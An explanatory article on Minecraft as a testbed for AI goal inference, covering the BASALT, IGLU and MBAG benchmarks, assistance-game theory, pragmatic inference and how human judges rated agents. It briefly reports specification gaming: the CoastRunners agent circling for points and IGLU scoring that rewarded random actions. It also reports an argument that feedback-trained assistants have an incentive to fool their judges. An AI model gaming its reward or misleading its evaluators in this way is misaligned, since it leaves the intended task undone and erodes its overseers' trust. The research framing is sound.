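# Minecraft as a test of whether AI assistants can infer what a person wants built

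## What is being tested, and what the agent gets to see

Minecraft is a video game about building with blocks. Since 2019, AI researchers have used it to study goal inference, or working out what a person wants from what they do, say or show. An assistant helping to build a house needs to know what the house should look like, but people rarely provide a complete plan. The experiments test how much of that plan a program can infer from recordings of play, written instructions, or the actions of a partner who is already building.

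Minecraft's world is a three-dimensional grid of cubes. Each cell holds one material, such as stone, glass or oak, and most cells hold air. A player sees the world from a character's point of view and uses a keyboard and mouse to walk, look around, and break or place blocks. In survival mode, players must gather their materials and can be hurt. Creative mode gives them unlimited materials, lets them fly and has no win condition. People use it to build cottages, roller coasters and cityscapes, often together, typing to each other in a chat window as they build.

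### Goals that resist a score

Many of the best-known game-playing programs learned by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a rule called the reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high total scores more likely. Someone has to write the reward function first, which is easy for Go because the rules of the game already define winning.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, picked four Minecraft tasks for which they expected a scoring rule to be hard to write. The agent must find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up a pair of animals, or build a new house in a village in the style of the existing houses, without damaging the village. Suppose a programmer tries to write a scoring rule for the house. Points for using the same materials as the neighbouring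 houses would reward a heap of planks. Points for walls and a roof require definitions of "wall" and "roof" that hold for every design. A score for resemblance to the nearest house would be highest for an exact copy, which is probably not what anyone wanted, and a penalty for damage requires deciding whether a flattened garden counts.

Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent follows such a rule literally but misses its purpose. Shah and colleagues recall the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent raised its score by circling endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the race. They attribute the problem to training agents as if the reward function fully defined good behaviour in every situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wanted.

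IGLU, a Minecraft competition on building from instructions, at first scored agents on the best moment of their attempt. According to Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022), in *IGLU 2022*, this scoring favoured particular kinds of behaviour, including choosing actions at random, so the organisers switched to scoring the final state.

Shah and colleagues also preferred an open world because agents can do well in many standard test games without being told the goal. In a lot of Atari games, a wrong move kills the player and ends the episode, so agents driven by curiosity alone, with no reward, tend to reach high scores. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, a learner that got the same reward whatever it did reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright earns points. Such results are little evidence of whether a method can learn what a person wants. Minecraft has less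 of this problem because an agent can survive whether it is meant to find a cave, build an animal pen or make a waterfall, so survival doesn't indicate which task the person wants done.

Behaviour cloning needs only recordings of people playing, not a reward function, which makes it attractive for tasks like the village house. Software records what is on the screen at each instant and which action the player takes. A network learns to predict the action from the screen, then plays by carrying out its own predictions. However, it copies actions without any separate account of what they were for, and a detour and a deliberate step look alike in the data. It also has little to copy once an error takes the agent somewhere the recorded players never went.

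### The 2019 case for an assistant

In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) at Facebook AI Research argued for studying helpers in Minecraft rather than solitary players. They proposed aiming for competence at many simple tasks that people specify in words, perhaps badly, instead of the usual goal of superhuman skill at one hard task.

In Minecraft, an ordinary script can place the blocks once it is given their positions, so the harder task is understanding the request. If a player asks for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top, the assistant must know what a tower and a smiley are and that "15" measures height. If the player then says "stop" and asks for every other block to be red, the assistant must recognise that the change applies to the unfinished tower and smiley, and that "stop" did not cancel the job. Szlam and colleagues thought the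 first request was manageable, but they thought it was beyond the technology of the time for the assistant to also learn from the player what "every other" meant.

They considered the problem approachable because the game is so constrained, with simple physics and a finite list of block types. They also expected requests to cluster, since nobody would ever ask for the vast majority of possible block arrangements. Goal inference depends heavily on that clustering. A few blocks in a rectangle could be the start of an astronomical number of structures, and an assistant can guess sensibly only because people build so few of them.

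Szlam and colleagues also wanted to know how well an agent could understand a player's intent when given the most helpful representation of the world that engineers could supply. They thought learning everything from raw pixels was too difficult in the near term and likely to distract from the language problem. Later projects differed on whether to supply such a representation or have agents learn from pixels.

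*CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes a working bot and a dataset that the same laboratory released. The most important part for later work is a set of 2,586 houses. Crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, each had 30 minutes in creative mode to build a house, with no further guidance. The server logged the time, builder, coordinate and block type of every building action, with a letter for "placed" or "broke", so the data include how each house was built as well as its finished form.

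Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset*, cleaned this collection. They dropped caves and underground shelters, and kept only the largest connected structure and the last action at any location. About 200 people had built the remaining houses, which average 635 blocks and 10.9 block types. Builders placed roughly 68% of blocks within one block of the previous one, because people tend to finish a wall before starting on something else. An assistant can use this regularity to help it guess how someone will finish a half-built wall.

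Six years later, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the houses in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, or MBAG, where an assistant helps build a house whose plan it cannot see. The plans had to fit into a space of 9 by 8 by 8 cells, so the researchers shrank houses that were up to twice that size. That space has 576 cells, fewer than the number of blocks in an average house from the cleaned collection. MBAG also allows only ten block types, counting air, while the people who built the original houses had hundreds.

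### Pixels and block grids

A program can receive the same Minecraft scene in two very different ways. Suppose the scene contains a column of three blue blocks, with a fourth on the ground directly behind it, hidden from the agent's position.

A pixel observation of the scene is the image on the player's screen. In IGLU, that image is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. The column appears as a patch of blue pixels, with no labels to show where one block ends and the next begins or how far away the column is. The fourth block is not in the image, so the agent would have to walk round to find it and remember it after turning away.

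A block grid represents the scene as a table read from the game's internal state. IGLU's building zone measures 11 by 11 by 9, so the table has 1,089 cells. If 0 stands for air and 1 for blue, four cells contain a 1 and the rest contain a 0. The table includes the hidden block just like the others, and it stays the same wherever the agent stands.

Gray and colleagues gave their bot both a line-of-sight view and a full block map. Even the line-of-sight view was easier to interpret than a screen, because it gave the block type and distance at each point instead of a colour. They noted that human players have no access to the block map, and advised against using it when comparing a bot's senses with a person's.

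The agent can read the grid without knowing the plan, though, because the grid lists blocks and doesn't label which ones form a house or a roof. Jernite, Srinet and colleagues (2019) observe in *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* that a bot is given the type of each block but still needs some form of perception to pick out a house or a hill.

The simulator that IGLU's organisers wrote for 2022 also runs much faster without images, at about 17,000 steps a second compared with about 4,000 with them. For methods that learn by trial and error over very many steps, that difference can determine whether a university laboratory can run the experiment.

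### What each line of work gives its agents

| Line of work | What the agent sees | How it learns the goal | Does a person act beside it? | How success is measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL BASALT | Pixels: the first-person screen image | Developers read a text description and train the agent on recorded human play or other human feedback | No | People compare videos of two agents |
| IGLU, building tracks | When tested: first-person pixels, inventory, compass and the text of a dialogue | From a person's written instructions | No, the dialogue is a recording | A program compares the result with the target structure; people also judged the leading agents in 2021 |
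| MBAG | Block grid, player positions and inventories; no pixels | From the actions of a partner who knows the plan | Yes, a simulated partner in training and real people in a later study | Share of the house completed, actions the partner needed, and ratings by the real people |

The entries in the last column differ because only some tasks have a stored target structure, the finished arrangement of blocks that the person wants. IGLU and MBAG both have one. The agent cannot read it when tested, but software can use it to give rewards in training and to count correct blocks afterwards. In MBAG, a correct placement or removal earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point. BASALT has no stored target for its village house, so people have to judge the result.

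In BASALT the description is a paragraph of English, but the agent never needs to read it because developers train a separate agent for each task. The organisers supply demonstrations that record, 20 times per second, a video frame from the player's point of view and the player's keyboard and mouse actions. The 2021 records also include details such as inventory and health. The organisers forbade contestants to extract any other data from the simulator, reasoning that the real world offers no such shortcut. The forum post *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a new version of the simulator for the second contest, with human-level observations and actions, so an agent had to open the inventory screen to craft an object.

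IGLU is harder to describe because its papers list more inputs than its agents had during evaluation. In 2021 it ran two tracks. The architect track asked for a program to play the person who gives instructions. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that this program received the type, colour and coordinates of every block in the target, so it had to explain the goal but did not have to infer it. In the builder track, the agent had to work out from a past conversation between two people what they had built, then reproduce it without asking questions.

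Their report lists the builder's inputs as an image, the inventory, the block grid, the agent's position and the dialogue. The list does not distinguish between training and evaluation, but IGLU's documentation for contestants does. The training version of the environment provided all of these inputs, as well as the target structure. The evaluation version provided a 64 by 64 image, the inventory, a compass and the chat text.

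The same mismatch came back in 2022. The task page, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022 IGLU Challenge*, described an agent that has a first-person view and must build a structure "without seeing what it should look like at the end", while the competition papers again listed the grid and the agent's position as inputs. A contestant, CH_do, asked about this in the forum thread *Is the `agentPos` and `grid` available during evaluation in aicrowd?* after their code crashed on the evaluation server because the position was missing. The organisers answered that neither input was available during evaluation, so the agent again had only pixels and text.

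However, pixels did not necessarily help the agent infer the goal. In the organisers' own 2022 entry, described in *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* (Skrynnik, Volovikova and colleagues, 2022), a language model that receives no image first turns the dialogue into a list of blocks and coordinates. A second component then uses the image to move to the right place and set each block down.

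The other 2022 track tested whether agents could tell when an instruction needed a clarifying question, and which question to ask. In this track, contestants had access to the block data. In a retrospective also titled *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) report that the winning teams mostly combined the instruction with the state of the block world, often by rewriting block colours and counts as a sentence.

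The assistant in MBAG receives a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells instead of an image. For each cell, it gets the block type, which player, if any, is standing there, and which player last placed or broke a block there. Human players see an ordinary Minecraft screen, which can show the planned house as translucent blocks, and software translates between their game and the assistant's grid. The record of who last changed each cell gives the assistant an exact trace of its partner's work, even behind a wall, whereas an assistant with only a screen would have to be looking the right way at the right moment.

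## How watching someone build can reveal the goal

Even an exact record of a person's work does not include their plan. To infer the plan, an assistant needs some idea of what people tend to do when they want a particular house. Researchers study this problem as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that at first only the person knows.

### The assistance game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an assistant that can see the world and everything a person does, but not which of a finite set of goals the person has chosen, such as which dish to cook or which folder to open. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a game with a similar setup as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making a machine's aims match those of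 the people around it.

In MBAG, a state of the game consists of the block grid and the players' positions and inventories. The person and the assistant each choose from their own set of actions, and a transition rule then gives the probability of each next state. The reward parameters, θ, encode what the person wants, which in MBAG is the whole target structure. The starting state and θ are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. The assistant therefore starts with some information about which goals are common.

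At every step both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R, and θ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy, π_H, can use θ. The assistant's policy, π_R, cannot, so it uses the full history of states and actions, because something the person did fifty steps ago may still be evidence. Together the two policies earn a joint expected return:

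J(π_H, π_R) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible goals, starting states and chance events.

J contains no separate reward for guessing θ, so the assistant gains from learning the goal only because it then builds better. The person gains from teaching it for the same reason. The assistant is meant to help satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that notices someone wants coffee in the morning should help them get it, not start wanting coffee itself.

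Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with habits, sensible or not, that the assistant must work around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, by contrast, treat the person as a player who may behave differently because an assistant is watching.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant can treat the person as part of its environment that responds to events with certain probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on a 2020 result by Rohin Shah and others, who showed that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent problem with hidden information, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden information is θ.

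Fern and colleagues picture it as a collection of ordinary planning problems, one for each possible goal, that all share the same states. The assistant starts in one of them and cannot see which, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it whenever the person acts. The equivalence lets researchers use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an assistant paired with a human model, which is a program that imitates how a person would act.

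An exact solution must give the assistant a good action for every belief it might come to hold, and each choice must account for how the person's next moves could change that belief. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect on the world, so the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

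They also called the cases behind their proof "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. House building is easier for an assistant, since the first wall already rules out many houses. For a restricted type of game, they showed that an assistant looking only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its average shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is three bits, so the assistant misses at most three bonuses on average.

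However, that guarantee requires that help never does harm, and a misplaced block in Minecraft does harm because somebody has to remove it. MBAG has more than 10^400 possible target structures, so no program can store a probability for each. Its training method, AssistanceZero, instead uses a neural network to make approximate predictions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a different version of the problem, in which the same two players repeat a game many times.

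### A wall of three blocks or four

Laidlaw and colleagues describe an episode in which their assistant built the walls of a house too tall. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others. An invented example shows how one broken block can justify breaking the rest.

Suppose a wall should be either three or four blocks high, and the assistant considers both equally likely. Part of a fourth row already stands. If the person wants three rows, there is a 0.3 probability that their next action is to break a fourth-row block. If they want four rows, they would do this only by mistake or for some unusual reason, with probability 0.02. The person breaks one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they want three rows is now

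(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.3 / 0.32 ≈ 0.94

Breaking the top row even once is strong evidence that a person wants three rows rather than four. People who want three rows usually do something else on a given turn, but people who want four almost never break the top row. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' probabilities of breaking the row, not on the size of either one.

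The assistant combines this belief with the reward to decide what to do. MBAG gives plus or minus one point per block, so before the correction, breaking a fourth-row block was worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points on average. After the correction, breaking another is worth 0.94 − 0.06, or about +0.88, and adding a block to that row is worth about −0.88.

The assistant can use the same numbers to decide when to wait. Suppose ten blocks stand in the fourth row and the person has not yet touched them. Breaking one now gains nothing on average. If the assistant leaves the row alone for a turn, there is a 16% chance that the person breaks a block, and removing the other nine would then gain about 0.88 points each. That chance makes waiting worth roughly 1.3 points on average. Meanwhile, the assistant can fill any gaps in the lower three rows, where it is sure to earn a point per block because those rows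 belong to the wall in both cases.

Inaction is evidence too. If the person does something other than break a fourth-row block, the probability of three rows drops from 0.5 to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.98), or about 0.42. After five such turns it is about 0.16, and the assistant has fairly good reason to finish the row. This only works if the person could have seen the problem. If they are busy on the far side of the house, the assistant shouldn't count their inaction as approval.

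*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways an assistant can act when it is uncertain about the goal. One averages across all the goals and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The other picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on that. After the correction, the averaging rule always breaks another block, while about 6% of the time the random rule would act as if the person wanted four rows. Even so, the random rule sometimes helped in the one problem of a certain type where the system's inferences were inaccurate and averaging failed.

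### Learning a reward first, or inferring it while helping

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that their choices are the best, or nearly the best, by their own standards. A robot can then optimise that reward. For the wall, the robot might study how the person built earlier houses, estimate how much they value a fourth row, and build accordingly.

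Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this arrangement as an assistance game with a learning phase, followed by a phase in which the robot works alone. The robot receives no more evidence in the second phase, so the best it can do is maximise the average reward under its final belief. In a continuing game, it can also put off the fourth row, do the work common to both plans, and treat a broken block as information about the goal.

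Current AI assistants mostly learn from human feedback. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant is then trained to score higher. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this gives the assistant an incentive to fool its judges and little reason to stay uncertain about what a user wants. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the goal θ itself, so a house that merely looks right earns nothing extra. MBAG can enforce this because it stores the target structure. Most requests to real assistants have no such record, so developers would have to supply simulated users with plausible goals.

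Reward learning has nevertheless been far easier to apply at scale. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on assistance games from 2017, recalls that by 2022 the standard method was to train a reward model and optimise against it, with no person acting alongside the AI. It attributes the limited uptake of assistance games mainly to the difficulty of using them with large models and in complicated settings. MBAG was an attempt to show that this difficulty can be overcome.

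### Acting so as to be understood

So far the person has behaved as if nobody were watching. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why they might not. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to someone and a paperclip 0.49. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If only the first two items counted, the person would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer a real preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

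Demonstrating a goal perfectly is not always the best way to teach it. The same researchers simulated a robot that watched someone steer it around a grid and then had to find the rewarding areas itself. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one designed to teach also visited other good spots. Across 500 random reward functions, the teaching demonstration gave the robot better estimates of the rewards.

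*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls a person pedagogic if they choose actions partly to show the robot what they want. A robot is pragmatic if it expects this and interprets the actions accordingly. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. The person does nothing for one turn. A literal robot, which assumes that people act as if it already knew their goal, learns too little from this to change its belief. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

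The pragmatic pair finished the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal approach, when there were four recipes and the simulated cook chose good actions fairly reliably. When the cook chose much more erratically, the figures were 29% and 24%. The method needs a partner whose choices carry information about the goal, and both sides must follow the same convention. Fisac and colleagues note that a person could press a blue button to ask for a red object, as long as the robot interpreted it the same way.

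Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) apply this reasoning to building blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Two blocks are stacked, and the person adds one block before the robot adds another. The target is either an L shape, which needs one new block on top and one at the side, or a lower shape, which needs both at the side. Say the robot gives the L a probability of 80%, but the person wants the lower shape and puts a block at the side.

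A literal robot assumes that people who want the lower shape always start at the side, while people who want the L have no reason to prefer either order and start at the side half the time. Seeing the person start at the side raises the probability of the lower shape only from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still expects an L, so it puts its block on top and spoils the structure. Starting on top would not have helped, because that block is already wrong for the lower shape, so the person has no move that gets them what they want. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the lower shape is below one third, even if the robot assumes that people choose perfectly.

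A pragmatic robot considers how a person who wanted the L would make that clear. They would place the top block first, since only the L has one. A block at the side therefore suggests that the person wants the lower shape, and the robot adds the second side block. Starting on top takes no extra effort, because someone who wants the L can place the two blocks in either order. The robot is also corrigible in this example, meaning that the person can correct it however confident it was at the start.

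Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own distinguishing action and using it carries no penalty, this reasoning gives an optimal solution after one step. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of each player's actions. MBAG is far outside that class because it has vastly more target structures than its roughly 20,000 possible actions, so no single block could identify the house. A human builder can only narrow the possibilities gradually. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games with such partial signals to future work.

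### When people do not act as expected

All these inferences depend on assumptions about what people do. In the wall example, suppose people who want four rows actually break a fourth-row block with probability 0.2, perhaps to put in a window. After a break, the correct probability that the person wants three rows is then 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, and breaking another block is worth only +0.2. An assistant that still assumes 0.02 will remove the row as confidently as before.

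Watching people for longer does not necessarily reveal the mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it can explain the same behaviour, and that choosing the simplest combination does not find the reasonable one. A person who keeps breaking the top row may want three rows and be good at building, or want four and be bad at it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes how psychologists get around this by setting up experiments in which they can assume they know what the participants want. MBAG allows the same thing because the human builder receives a plan, which researchers can compare with what the builder does. This still assumes that people copying an assigned house act much like people building their own.

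*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) raises what is probably the most serious objection to pragmatic assistants. Suppose that in the block example, four in five people want the L. Some people signal their goal by starting on top whenever they want an L, and others don't think about the robot and choose the order at random. The literal robot always ends up with an L. The pragmatic robot understands everyone who signals, but misreads half of the L builders who don't.

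| Share of structures completed correctly | Person signals | Person does not signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in every game where the two players share a payoff, although there can be ties. By definition, the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a person who signals, and the literal robot is the best partner for a person who doesn't. With a literal robot, a person who signals also does at least as well as one who doesn't. So reading a person who signals literally is never worse than looking for signals from someone who isn't sending any.

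They then tested the two robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 online participants moved through a grid where each tile colour was either safe or lost them points. The experimenters told one group that a learner would watch their moves and then have to apply what it had learned. Even with this group, the literal robot worked out the rules slightly more often than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

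A model that predicts people better would not necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which the better predictor is worse at inferring the goal, because it gives the one ambiguous action the same probability under both goals and so can't use it to tell them apart. Similarly, a human model in Minecraft could score well by predicting that the next block will go beside the last one, which is usually true whatever the house is meant to look like. To choose between three rows and four, the assistant needs to know which actions are more likely under one goal than the other, and those actions may be rare.

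Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, whether or not its model of them is accurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. The table supports both sides. With the literal robot, the one person in five who wants the lower shape never gets it, even after learning how the robot works. With the pragmatic robot, everyone can succeed, but only once they know the code, so it is better for a partner with time to learn but riskier for a stranger. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on a calculated example, though, whereas Milli and Dragan used data from people. Neither analysis considers that a Minecraft player can break a misplaced block and let the assistant learn from that.

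People may also be unsure of their own goals. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who had to try options to learn which ones they liked. A robot that treated their early experiments as settled preferences could leave them worse off than if they had no help. In Minecraft, a builder might add a fourth row just to see how it looks.

One response is to stop inferring the reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) cites the harm that slightly wrong rewards can do, and instead trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much the person's actions can influence what happens next. But an assistant with no estimate of the goal has less reason to finish the roof. Fern and colleagues kept the inference and let the assistant learn about the individual, starting from the assumption that the person is close to rational and revising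 it as it watches them act. In two game-like environments, assistants built in this framework substantially reduced the work human participants had to do.

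## How human judges compared agents in the BASALT competitions

The BASALT competitions ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. The organisers wrote a description of each task, and contestants trained agents to carry it out. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the people who later judged videos of the agents read the same description. This differs from an assistance game, in which the goal belongs to one person and that person's reward determines whether the assistant succeeded. BASALT had no such person.

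### The four tasks

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reproduce the instructions that contestants received in 2022.

| Task | What the agent must do | Where it starts, and with what | Time limit | What is hard to score by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | "Look around for a cave" and press Escape once inside, without digging down from the surface | Open plains | 3 minutes | Which hollows count as caves |
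| Make a waterfall | Build "a beautiful waterfall", then move and "take a scenic picture" of it by pressing Escape | Mountains, with a water bucket, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | 5 minutes | Beauty, of both the waterfall and the view |
| Pen animals | Fence in at least two animals of one kind, and no other kind, next to a village house, with a gate and without harming the village | In or near a village, with fences, gates, carrots, wheat and wheat seeds | 5 minutes | Harm to the village |
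| Build a house | Build a new house "in the style of the village", in an appropriate place and without harming the village, then turn slowly to show the walls and roof | In or near a village of any type, with building materials for different regions | 12 minutes | Matching style, a suitable place, harm to the village |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ends the episode serves as the photograph. In 2021 the agent took the photograph by throwing a snowball, and it carried two buckets of water instead of one.

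A program with access to the game's internal state could score much of the pen task by counting the animals, checking that they are all of one kind and looking for gaps in the fence. Harm to the village is harder to score. The instructions give examples, such as taking animals from an existing pen, damaging a farm or attacking villagers, but they also warn that the agent may need to reshape the ground to make room. For the house, the organisers said they were more interested in "slight deviations" from the existing houses than in exact copies, which rules out a simple score for resemblance.

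### From two videos to a verdict

In 2022, when a team submitted an agent, the organisers ran it in a fixed set of worlds and recorded its view of the game. Judging began after the submission deadline. Minecraft generates a world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same landscape. A judge watched two agents attempt the same task from the same seed, so neither could win just because it started beside a cave.

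The organisers later published the 2022 verdicts, along with recordings of people doing the tasks, as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD). *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) shows the form that judges filled in, with the task description at the top and the two videos side by side. Judges could look at examples of good attempts. Below the videos, they answered questions about particular points, such as whether each player had created a waterfall and which had chosen the better place for it. They then chose the better player overall, or declared a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters.

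The form for judging the waterfall task still described ending the task with a snowball, as in 2021, although agents now ended it by pressing Escape. This probably had little effect, because judges also had to answer whether the video ended with the player looking at its own waterfall.

### From verdicts to ratings

The organisers turned the verdicts into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft Research built for matching players on its Xbox gaming service. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, assumes that a player's performance in a single game is their skill plus random noise. The player with the higher performance wins, unless the two performances are so close that the game is a draw. Nobody can observe skill directly, so the system keeps an estimate of it, m, and an uncertainty, s, and revises both after each game.

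In BASALT the players are agents, and a game is one judge's comparison of two videos. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(2β² + s_A² + s_B²))

Here β is the size of the noise in one performance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. Suppose two agents have ratings of 27 and 25, each with an uncertainty of 1. With β = 4.17, the default in Heungsub Lee's *TrueSkill* software, the first agent's chance of winning is Φ(2 / 6.06), or about 63%. It would lose more than a third of the time, so a few verdicts can't establish which agent is better.

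Draws make the difference even harder to detect. If judges call a draw in 80% of comparisons between equally good agents, the same model predicts that in 100 comparisons the agent rated 27 will win about 18, lose about 6 and draw the rest.

A draw is still evidence of how two players compare. In Lee's software, new players start with a rating of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33. If one beats the other, the ratings move to 29.4 and 20.6. If they draw, both ratings stay at 25 and the uncertainty falls to 6.46, because a draw suggests that they are about equally good. Repeated draws can show that two agents are close, but not which is ahead.

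For each comparison in 2022, the software chose the pair of agents whose comparison was expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the most informative games are the ones whose results are hardest to predict. Choosing pairs this way saves money, but it tends to match agents of similar skill, which makes draws more likely.

The ranking in the first contest settled only after thousands of comparisons, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Even then, the uncertainty for a single entry was typically about 0.7.

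### Combining the tasks

Each agent received a separate rating for each task, since an agent that is good at finding caves may be useless at building. To combine them, the organisers converted every rating x into a normalised score:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

In this formula, μ is the average rating of all the entries on that task, and σ is the standard deviation of those ratings, not TrueSkill's uncertainty about one agent. An entry's final result depends on its normalised scores across the four tasks, and dividing by σ prevents a task with widely spread ratings from dominating.

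The denominator can't fall below 1, because σ is tiny when all the agents behave alike, and dividing by it would turn noise into large differences. In the 2021 house task, for example, nobody made much progress, and the normalised scores ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 would have raised the best score to roughly 2, even though the gaps between entries were well within the ratings' uncertainty.

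The floor affected the prizes. The formula in Shah and colleagues' original proposal had no floor, and applying it to the published scores drops the winning team from first place to fourth. With the floor, the house task hardly counted, so the 2021 ranking barely reflects which agents were better at matching a village's style.

### Draws and the quality of the verdicts

In 2021, a small pool of hired contractors compared the agents, and about 80% of their verdicts were draws. The 2021 retrospective thanks eight people by name for providing the comparisons.

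For the 2022 competition, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Applicants needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99%. They also had to pass a quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which items a player can eat and which creatures can hurt them. The organisers checked the judges' written justifications and threw out 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 valid answers from 65 judges, each of whom supplied at most about a tenth.

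Draws made up 28% of the verdicts for the cave, 31% for the waterfall and 44% for both the pen and the house. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the change of judges may explain the fall in draws from 80%. But the agents had also changed, as many teams now started from VPT, a model OpenAI had trained on online videos of Minecraft play. The 2022 agents could all navigate the game world, which gave judges more to compare. The organisers also included recordings of two expert human players and an agent that acted randomly, which must have been easier to tell apart from the rest. The lower draw rate is therefore weak evidence that the new judges were more discerning.

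The pen task had the highest draw rate of the four, even though its checklist is the clearest. A checklist doesn't help a judge much in choosing between two agents if both fail nearly everything on it.

Judging was also expensive, costing the organisers nearly $15,000 in 2022, or almost $5 for each valid verdict. They had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes, but judges took about five on average, and a little over six for a pair of house videos. Two house videos that run to the time limit last 24 minutes in total, so judges probably skipped through the longer videos.

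### Judging one quality at a time

BEDD contains 27,905 points of comparison, counting both the overall verdicts and the answers to specific questions. For the house-building task, judges compared the houses on location, choice of blocks, match with the village's style, attractiveness and resemblance to a house. They also noted any harm to the village and said which player seemed more human.

These answers show where an agent fell short. The agent from GoUp, the team that won in 2022, created waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, but it did much worse on the other waterfall questions, including whether it had picked a good place and taken a good picture. Under a rule that checked only for a new waterfall, the agent would have scored almost as high as a person, despite its poor results on the parts of the task that depend on taste. In the cave task, judges thought the same agent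 was reasonably good at heading for places likely to have caves, but it struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that recognises caves may have been holding it back.

This analysis covers the 394 comparisons among six players: GoUp, the runner-up, a behaviour-cloning baseline, the random agent and the two humans. About 100 comparisons per task are enough to detect a large gap between an agent and a person, but too few to tell two similar agents apart.

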